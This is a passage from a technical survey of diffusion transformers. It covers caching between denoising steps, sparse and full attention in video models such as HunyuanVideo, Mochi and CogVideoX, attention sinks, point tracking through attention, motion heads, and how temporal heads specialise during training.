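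ClusCa also uses TaylorSeer's forecast, and most of its improvement comes from that forecast. On DiT-XL/2, the forecast lowered FID by 5.5 points, and recomputing tokens lowered it by another 0.5. On HunyuanVideo with $N=6$, recomputing 32 tokens raised the VBench score only from 79.78 to 79.96.

The next table gives results for larger models, relative to the same model without caching. Zheng and colleagues measured the TaylorSeer figures.

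| Model | Method | Reduction in computation | Speed-up | Quality, without → with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev], 50 steps | TaylorSeer, $N=5$ | 4.16× | 3.46× | ImageReward 0.990 → 0.986 |
| FLUX.1 [dev], 50 steps | ClusCa, $N=6$ | 4.96× | 3.62× | ImageReward 0.990 → 0.995 |
| FLUX.1 [dev], 30 steps | CorGi | – | 2.00× | ImageReward 1.08 → 1.06 |
| SD3.5-Large, 50 steps | CorGi | – | 2.09× | ImageReward 1.09 → 1.02 |
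| HunyuanVideo | TaylorSeer, $N=6$ | 5.56× | 4.22× | VBench 80.66 → 79.78 |
| Wan2.1-14B, 50 steps | PreciseCache | 2.69× | 2.63× | VBench 83.62 → 83.43 |

### When a picture becomes fixed

If layout forms early, an early cached step should do a different kind of damage from a late one. Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, studied the order in which DiT-XL/2 settles a picture. They generated two pictures at once, from related but different noise, and let each attend to the other with strength $g$:

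$$\text{output}_A=\frac{1}{1+g}\big(\text{attention within }A+g\cdot\text{attention from }A\text{ to }B\big)$$

The two connected image generations were separated after a chosen step and continued with independent noise. The longer a property needs the connection to match in both final images, the later it becomes fixed. The synchronization gap in the finished images is how many steps earlier coarse structure becomes fixed than fine detail. In 100-step runs, it was about 39 to 41 steps for all but weak connections.

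They also looked for a gap inside the network, this time holding $g$ constant. At about the step where the two pictures settled on the same general content, they measured how much of the initial difference between the pictures' activations remained, separately for its strongest and weakest directions. With no connection, the weaker directions kept clearly more of their difference only in about the last five of the 28 blocks. At $g=0.3$, this gap had almost disappeared.

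The evidence on timing is stronger than the evidence on depth. The strong and weak directions come from the activations, and Albrychiewicz and colleagues did not show that these directions correspond to coarse and fine parts of the image. The main timing test used one ImageNet class, 32 pairs of pictures and a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. FLUX.1 and SD3 normally add no fresh noise, so "fixed" means something slightly different for them.

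Albrychiewicz and colleagues suggest reusing features in the early steps and computing the late steps and final blocks exactly, to protect detail. They did not test this, and PreciseCache's single-step experiment supports the opposite schedule. Albrychiewicz and colleagues' own result is also a reason to be careful with the early steps, because an error made while the layout is forming can move or replace an object.

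### Accumulated errors and short schedules

A full step refreshes the features but does not remove the errors that earlier skipped steps left in the latent. These errors can build up, especially with longer gaps between full steps. On FLUX.1 [dev], TaylorSeer's LPIPS distance rose from 0.23 at $N=3$ to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.51 at $N=5$, 7 and 9. As with non-vital blocks, steps that can be skipped one at a time cannot necessarily be skipped together.

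Distilled models offer less computation to reuse. In a four-step model, skipping one step saves at most a quarter of the computation, and each step changes the latent much more than in an undistilled model. *1.x-Distill* (2026) notes that neighbouring steps are too different for simple reuse to be reliable. According to *Beyond Few-Step Inference* (2026), caching within a single generation often becomes ineffective on video models distilled to four to eight steps, because distillation has already removed much of the redundancy that caching exploits.

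Some redundant computation can remain in models distilled to eight steps. Shen and colleagues' learned forecast made the eight-step Qwen-Image-Lightning 1.63 times as fast, with an LPIPS distance of 0.15. *Fine-Grained Caching for Diffusion Transformers with Few Calibration Conditions* (2025) also reports that caching works on an eight-step distilled FLUX. But distillation alone saved more time than caching alone. Qwen-Image-Lightning took 17.8 seconds per image without caching, while the 50-step Qwen-Image took 23.5 seconds with Shen and colleagues' most aggressive caching setting.

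## Video models: attention across space and time

Video generators use the same kind of transformer as SD3 and FLUX.1, but a clip produces far more tokens than a picture. Their autoencoders compress time as well as space. In the three models that Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, examined, the encoder turns the first frame into a latent frame of its own and each following group of four frames into one more. It also shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight. HunyuanVideo, for example, generates 129 frames at 1280 by 720. With patches of 2 by 2, this gives

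$$1+\frac{128}{4}=33\text{ latent frames},\qquad \frac{1280}{16}\times\frac{720}{16}=3{,}600\text{ tokens per frame},\qquad 33\times3{,}600=118{,}800\text{ tokens.}$$

The model puts these tokens in a single sequence, row by row and frame by frame. According to *Sparse VideoGen* (2025), generating a five-second clip takes almost an hour on an A100 GPU, and attention accounts for more than 80 percent of that time.

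### Separate or full attention

Earlier video models reduced this cost by alternating two kinds of attention. In spatial attention, a token attends only to its own frame. In temporal attention, it attends only to the tokens at its own position in the other frames. Full 3D attention lets every token attend to every other. With $F$ latent frames of $S$ tokens, the number of weights per head is

$$\text{separate: }\;FS^2+SF^2\qquad\qquad\text{full: }\;(FS)^2,$$

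the comparison that *Text2Sign* (2026) gives for its own separate design. For the HunyuanVideo clip, that is 0.43 billion weights against 14.1 billion, or 33 times as many.

The extra computation in full attention lets any two tokens exchange information directly. Suppose a ball moves from the left of one frame to the right of the next. With separate spatial and temporal attention, the two ball tokens share neither a frame nor a position, so information has to pass through a third token. *CogVideoX* (2024) argues that this makes large movements hard to keep consistent, and uses full attention over text and video tokens together. HunyuanVideo and Mochi also use joint attention, while Wan2.1 applies full attention to the video tokens and brings in the text through separate cross-attention.

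### Two patterns in a toy clip

Even with full attention, many heads use only a small part of the map. Take a clip of three frames with four tokens each, so that tokens 1–4 belong to the first frame, 5–8 to the second and 9–12 to the third:

| Query | An ideal spatial head attends to | An ideal temporal head attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Token 2 (frame 1, second position) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 6, 10 |
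| Token 6 (frame 2, second position) | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 6, 10 |
| Token 11 (frame 3, third position) | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 3, 7, 11 |

On a 12 by 12 map with queries as rows and keys as columns, the spatial head fills three 4 by 4 squares along the main diagonal, using 48 of the 144 weights. The temporal head fills the main diagonal and two parallel lines on each side of it, spaced four columns apart, using 36 weights.

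In practice, heads are not strictly spatial or temporal. For HunyuanVideo, *Sparse VideoGen* lets a spatial head attend to 10 of the 33 latent frames, and a temporal head attend to a band as wide as a third of each frame. The width matters because a strictly temporal head would attend to the same place in every frame, even after the object there had moved.

### The same stripes, but different videos

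Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers*, found these diagonals in several models and across prompts. The diagonals were weaker farther from the main diagonal because tokens attend less to distant frames.

Despite the shared pattern, attention maps differ in ways that control the video. When Wen and colleagues copied Wan2.1's self-attention maps from a video of a moving car into a run with a prompt about a running dog, the result still resembled the car video. With a prompt closer to the original, the same method turned the car red and kept the camera movement. Changing the car to a truck worked less well. When they tested layers individually, only the maps from layer 3 imposed the source video's structure. These are individual examples, but they agree with evidence from image models, and from *QK-Edit* on HunyuanVideo, that queries and keys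 hold the layout.

### Which attention a model can skip

Wen and colleagues tested whether Mochi, a model with 10 billion parameters, could leave out the attention weights closest to zero. They ran each denoising step once to find the smallest weights in every head, then ran it again without them. This is too slow to be useful, but it is about the least disruptive way to remove weights. Removing just 10 percent of them still made the video visibly worse.

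Layers 44 and 45 were responsible. When Wen and colleagues changed one layer at a time, most layers tolerated losing 20 percent of their attention weights, but these two did not. With these two left intact, the videos remained reasonably good after the other layers had lost 70 percent. The attention maps of the two sensitive layers looked like the others, so a sparse-looking map is not enough to show that a layer can do without its small weights.

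Dividing the scores in layer 44 by 0.2 before the softmax changed the video considerably but usually kept its quality high. The division raises the ratio between any two weights to the fifth power, so a weight one-tenth as large as another becomes one hundred-thousandth as large. Layer 44 can apparently still work when its small weights are close to zero, yet it fails when they are masked out, which makes the sensitivity harder to explain.

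*Sparse VideoGen* got much better results by sorting the heads. It takes 1 percent of the queries in each head and computes their outputs three times: with full attention, with a spatial mask and with a temporal mask. The head then uses whichever mask gives the output closer to full attention. The sorting adds about 3 percent to the running time. PSNR measures similarity to the video from full attention:

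| Mask | CogVideoX-1.5, PSNR | HunyuanVideo, PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial in every head | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| Temporal in every head | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Better mask for each head | 30.0 | 29.5 |

Generation became 2.28 times as fast on CogVideoX-1.5 and 1.92 times as fast on HunyuanVideo. All three versions do about the same amount of computation, so the large gap between the last row and the others is good evidence that the heads differ.

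*Sparse VideoGen* disagrees with Wen and colleagues less than it appears to. The "30% sparsity" it reports is the share of attention it computes, so it skips about 70 percent, as much as Mochi tolerated outside its two sensitive layers. It was also tested on other models, which may have no such layers. It keeps full attention for the first 25 percent of the steps, when the layout forms, whereas Wen and colleagues reduced attention at every step. It also always keeps the text and the first frame, but this probably explains little, because removing only the smallest weights already keeps any token that attracts much attention. Running *Sparse VideoGen* on Mochi, with and without full attention in layers 44 and 45, would resolve the disagreement.

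Researchers also disagree about whether a head keeps its type. *Sparse VideoGen* reports that the same head can be spatial for one prompt and temporal for another, and *Training-free and Adaptive Sparse Attention for Efficient Long Video Generation* (2025) also found that patterns vary with the prompt. In *Sparse-vDiT*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared attention maps from 50 prompts and found that the pattern depended on the layer and head, and hardly on the text. They chose each head's mask in advance from a few samples and made HunyuanVideo 1.85 times as fast, with a PSNR of about 27. A head's rough type therefore seems stable enough to be useful, even if the best mask sometimes changes.

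These methods skip pairs of tokens within a step, unlike PreciseCache, which speeds up Wan2.1 by reusing outputs between steps. Some heads can be skipped entirely. Chen and colleagues skipped 3 percent of HunyuanVideo's heads with an LPIPS distance of 0.06, but at 10 percent the distance rose to 0.22.

### Sinks and the first frame

Wen and colleagues found attention sinks consistently in Mochi, occasionally in HunyuanVideo, and not in Wan or CogVideoX. In Mochi they occur only in the last four layers. More than 80 percent of the heads in layers 46 and 47 have one, and the same heads have them for every prompt. In SD3, nearly all the sinks were text tokens, but Mochi's are video tokens, mostly from the first latent frame. Their position within the frame looks random.

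Mochi's sinks fit the idea that a sink lets a head add almost nothing. Their value vectors are unusually short, and switching off all the sink heads, about 4 percent of the total, didn't reduce the quality of the example video, while switching off the same number of random heads did. When Wen and colleagues reset and retrained the last four blocks of a Mochi variant with the rest frozen, the sinks disappeared and the blocks tolerated the loss of 20 percent of their weights. This architecture therefore doesn't require sinks or sensitivity to losing weights.

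The first latent frame also has the largest massive activations. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, found this in four models, with smaller activations at the borders of later frames and the smallest inside them. Three of the models were versions of Wan or CogVideoX, families in which Wen and colleagues saw no sinks, so massive activations and sinks are separate here too.

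Cheng and colleagues trace the pattern to the autoencoder. The first latent frame encodes one real frame, while later ones encode four, and it carries about a quarter as much content. At the borders, the encoder fills in missing neighbours with zeros. Even a clip of a single colour produced a latent with a visible ring around its edge, and the massive activations appeared along that ring.

They also changed the massive channel in Wan2.1 directly. Setting it to zero in the first frame and in the border rows made the updates from attention and the MLP 1.3 to 1.5 times as large in those tokens. Raising it to 2.5 times the largest value in the clip cut the updates to about half. This supports the explanation that massive activations control the scale of a token's other values after normalisation, though the channel may also carry other information.

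### Following a point from frame to frame

Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, asked where a model keeps track of which points in different frames belong together. Their framework, DiffTrack, uses 100 generated clips per model, half with moving animals and half with a moving camera. CoTracker, an existing tracking network, supplies the reference paths. To follow a point $p$ from the first frame to frame $j$, DiffTrack compares its query with every key in that frame:

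$$p^{\,j}=\arg\max_x\; q^{1}(p)\cdot k^{j}(x)$$

Matching points this way was more accurate than comparing the attention layer's output features. Accuracy alone does not show that a layer influences the video, so DiffTrack combines it with how strongly the point attends to its match and how much of its attention goes to other frames. In CogVideoX-2B, which has 30 layers, the 20 best combinations of layer and timestep all came from one layer. A few layers also dominated in CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo. Matching improved during denoising but worsened slightly near the end.

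Some layers produced high-confidence matches that were wrong. When an object moved, they still matched a point on it to its old position in every later frame, as a perfect temporal head would.

Nam and colleagues then tracked points in real videos without any training for the task. The scores are the percentage of points within 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels of the true position, averaged over the five distances:

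| Features | TAP-Vid-Kinetics | TAP-Vid-DAVIS |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (U-Net) | 42.9 | 39.7 |
| HunyuanVideo | 45.5 | 44.1 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 49.2 | 46.9 |

The advantage over DINOv2 on DAVIS is in precision, since DINOv2 is slightly ahead of CogVideoX-5B within 16 pixels, at 85.8 percent against 84.3 percent. A version of CogVideoX-2B fine-tuned to animate a given picture scored only 16.4 on DAVIS. Nam and colleagues attribute this low score to training that rewards preserving the first frame and produces little motion.

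To test whether the matching layers affect generation, the researchers set attention between frames to zero in layers 13, 17 and 21 of CogVideoX-2B and steered the normal prediction away from the damaged one. Raters preferred the motion in the steered videos in 85 percent of comparisons for CogVideoX-2B and 59 percent for CogVideoX-5B, which indicates that attention between frames in these layers does affect generation. But annotators had chosen the 100 clips for their consistent motion, so the analysis provides little evidence about what happens when matching fails.

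### Motion heads and structure heads

In *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2026) sorted individual attention heads in CogVideoX using spatial and temporal masks. They turned each head's best matches into a map of how far and in which direction each patch moves. Maps from temporal heads agreed better with measured motion than those from spatial heads. A second group, the structure heads, has low entropy, meaning that each token concentrates its attention on a few others.

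Their method, HALO, transfers motion from a reference video by adjusting the latent until its displacement map matches the reference's. The choice of heads affected how faithfully the new video followed the motion:

| Heads used for the displacement map | Motion fidelity |
|---|---|
| Temporal ("motion") | 66.2 |
| All | 63.1 |
| Spatial | 53.6 |

HALO also copies the reference's value vectors into the structure heads. Without this step, motion fidelity fell to 61.3, and one example contained two penguins instead of one. With it, HALO turned a rhino into a lion and kept the layout. Values mostly carry content in image models, but if a token attends almost only to itself and its neighbours, the copied values stay where they were, which would help explain why the layout is preserved.

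The disadvantage of spatial heads is large enough to take seriously, but the 3-point gap between motion heads and all heads is too small, because HALO is very sensitive to its settings. Using 10 optimisation steps instead of 12 lowered motion fidelity to 50.1, and using 15 lowered it to 56.0. Settings tuned for motion heads may suit the other sets of heads less well. The comparison also tests which heads describe motion usefully, not which heads produce motion when the model generates a video.

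Zeroing heads during generation addresses that second question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, working on the cross-attention of the small Wan2.1 model and mainly using a video of a bouncing basketball. Within the first few steps, many heads developed maps that traced the ball's path. The path collapsed when they zeroed the few of these heads that also contributed strongly to the model's prediction, but it barely changed when they zeroed others with an equally clear trace. A map that follows the motion is therefore not enough to identify a head that causes it.

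Li and colleagues blame RoPE for some impossible motion, such as a ball that stops in mid-air. In the first steps, the ball has several possible positions in each frame. Self-attention favours the same place across frames, so once the ball's position is fixed in one frame, it can shift the ball in neighbouring frames towards that spot. Slowing the row and column rotations in the first five steps, much as LooseRoPE does in image editing, raised a score for physical plausibility from 29.5 to 39.9 percent. Rewriting the prompts alone raised it to 44.3 percent, and using both methods raised it to 58.9 percent, so RoPE is at most one cause among several.

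The information that attention gathers across frames ends up in a small part of the sequence. Kneifl and colleagues trained linear probes on simulated videos of rolling, colliding and thrown balls. Probes on the 1 to 2 percent of tokens around the ball predicted its motion better than probes on an average over all tokens. Gravity cannot be read from a single frame, yet the ball's tokens in one latent frame explained 41 to 81 percent of the variation in gravity, compared with 7 to 12 percent for the same part of the clean latent. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction for "right" made balls that had rolled left roll right, more often than changing the prompt did.

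### How temporal heads specialise during training

All these studies examine finished models. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, followed every temporal head through nine training runs of Open-Sora models with 306 million to 1.03 billion parameters. These models use separate spatial and temporal attention, so each temporal head simply distributes its weight over 16 frames. The measure of concentration is

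$$C=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log 16},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{i=1}^{16}p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the weight on frame $i$. Equal attention to all 16 frames gives 0, equal attention to four frames gives 0.5, and attention to a single frame gives 1.

In one run of the 760-million-parameter model, the average over all 448 heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110, while 16 heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488. Between 3.6 and 12.8 percent of heads met the criteria for specialisation in the four main runs, and the average stayed flat or fell in all nine runs. Part of this contrast follows from the method, since a head had to rise by more than 0.1 to count. The informative result is that few heads did so and that an average over all heads would have hidden them.

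The location of the specialised heads was only partly repeatable. Two runs of the 760-million-parameter model shared five specialised heads, compared with 0.8 expected by chance, and all five were in the first block. Within that block, the overlap was no greater than chance. Training thus seems to favour the first block without fixing the role of any particular head. One head mostly attended to the next frame in one run and to the previous frame in the other.

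Ha and colleagues examined the final maps of 34 specialised heads. In 20 of them, tokens attended mainly to their own frame, and in 13, mainly to neighbouring frames. In separate temporal attention, a token that attends to its own frame attends only to itself, so many of these specialised temporal heads pass comparatively little information between frames.

It is unclear whether these heads improve the video. Ha and colleagues disabled ten of them and found no significant change in warp error, which measures how much consecutive frames differ after correcting for motion. But warp error rises strongly with the amount of movement, so a less coherent video can score well if it contains less movement. The models were also small and trained only on UCF-101, a dataset of human action videos. Heads in full 3D attention may develop differently because they can follow an object to a new position.
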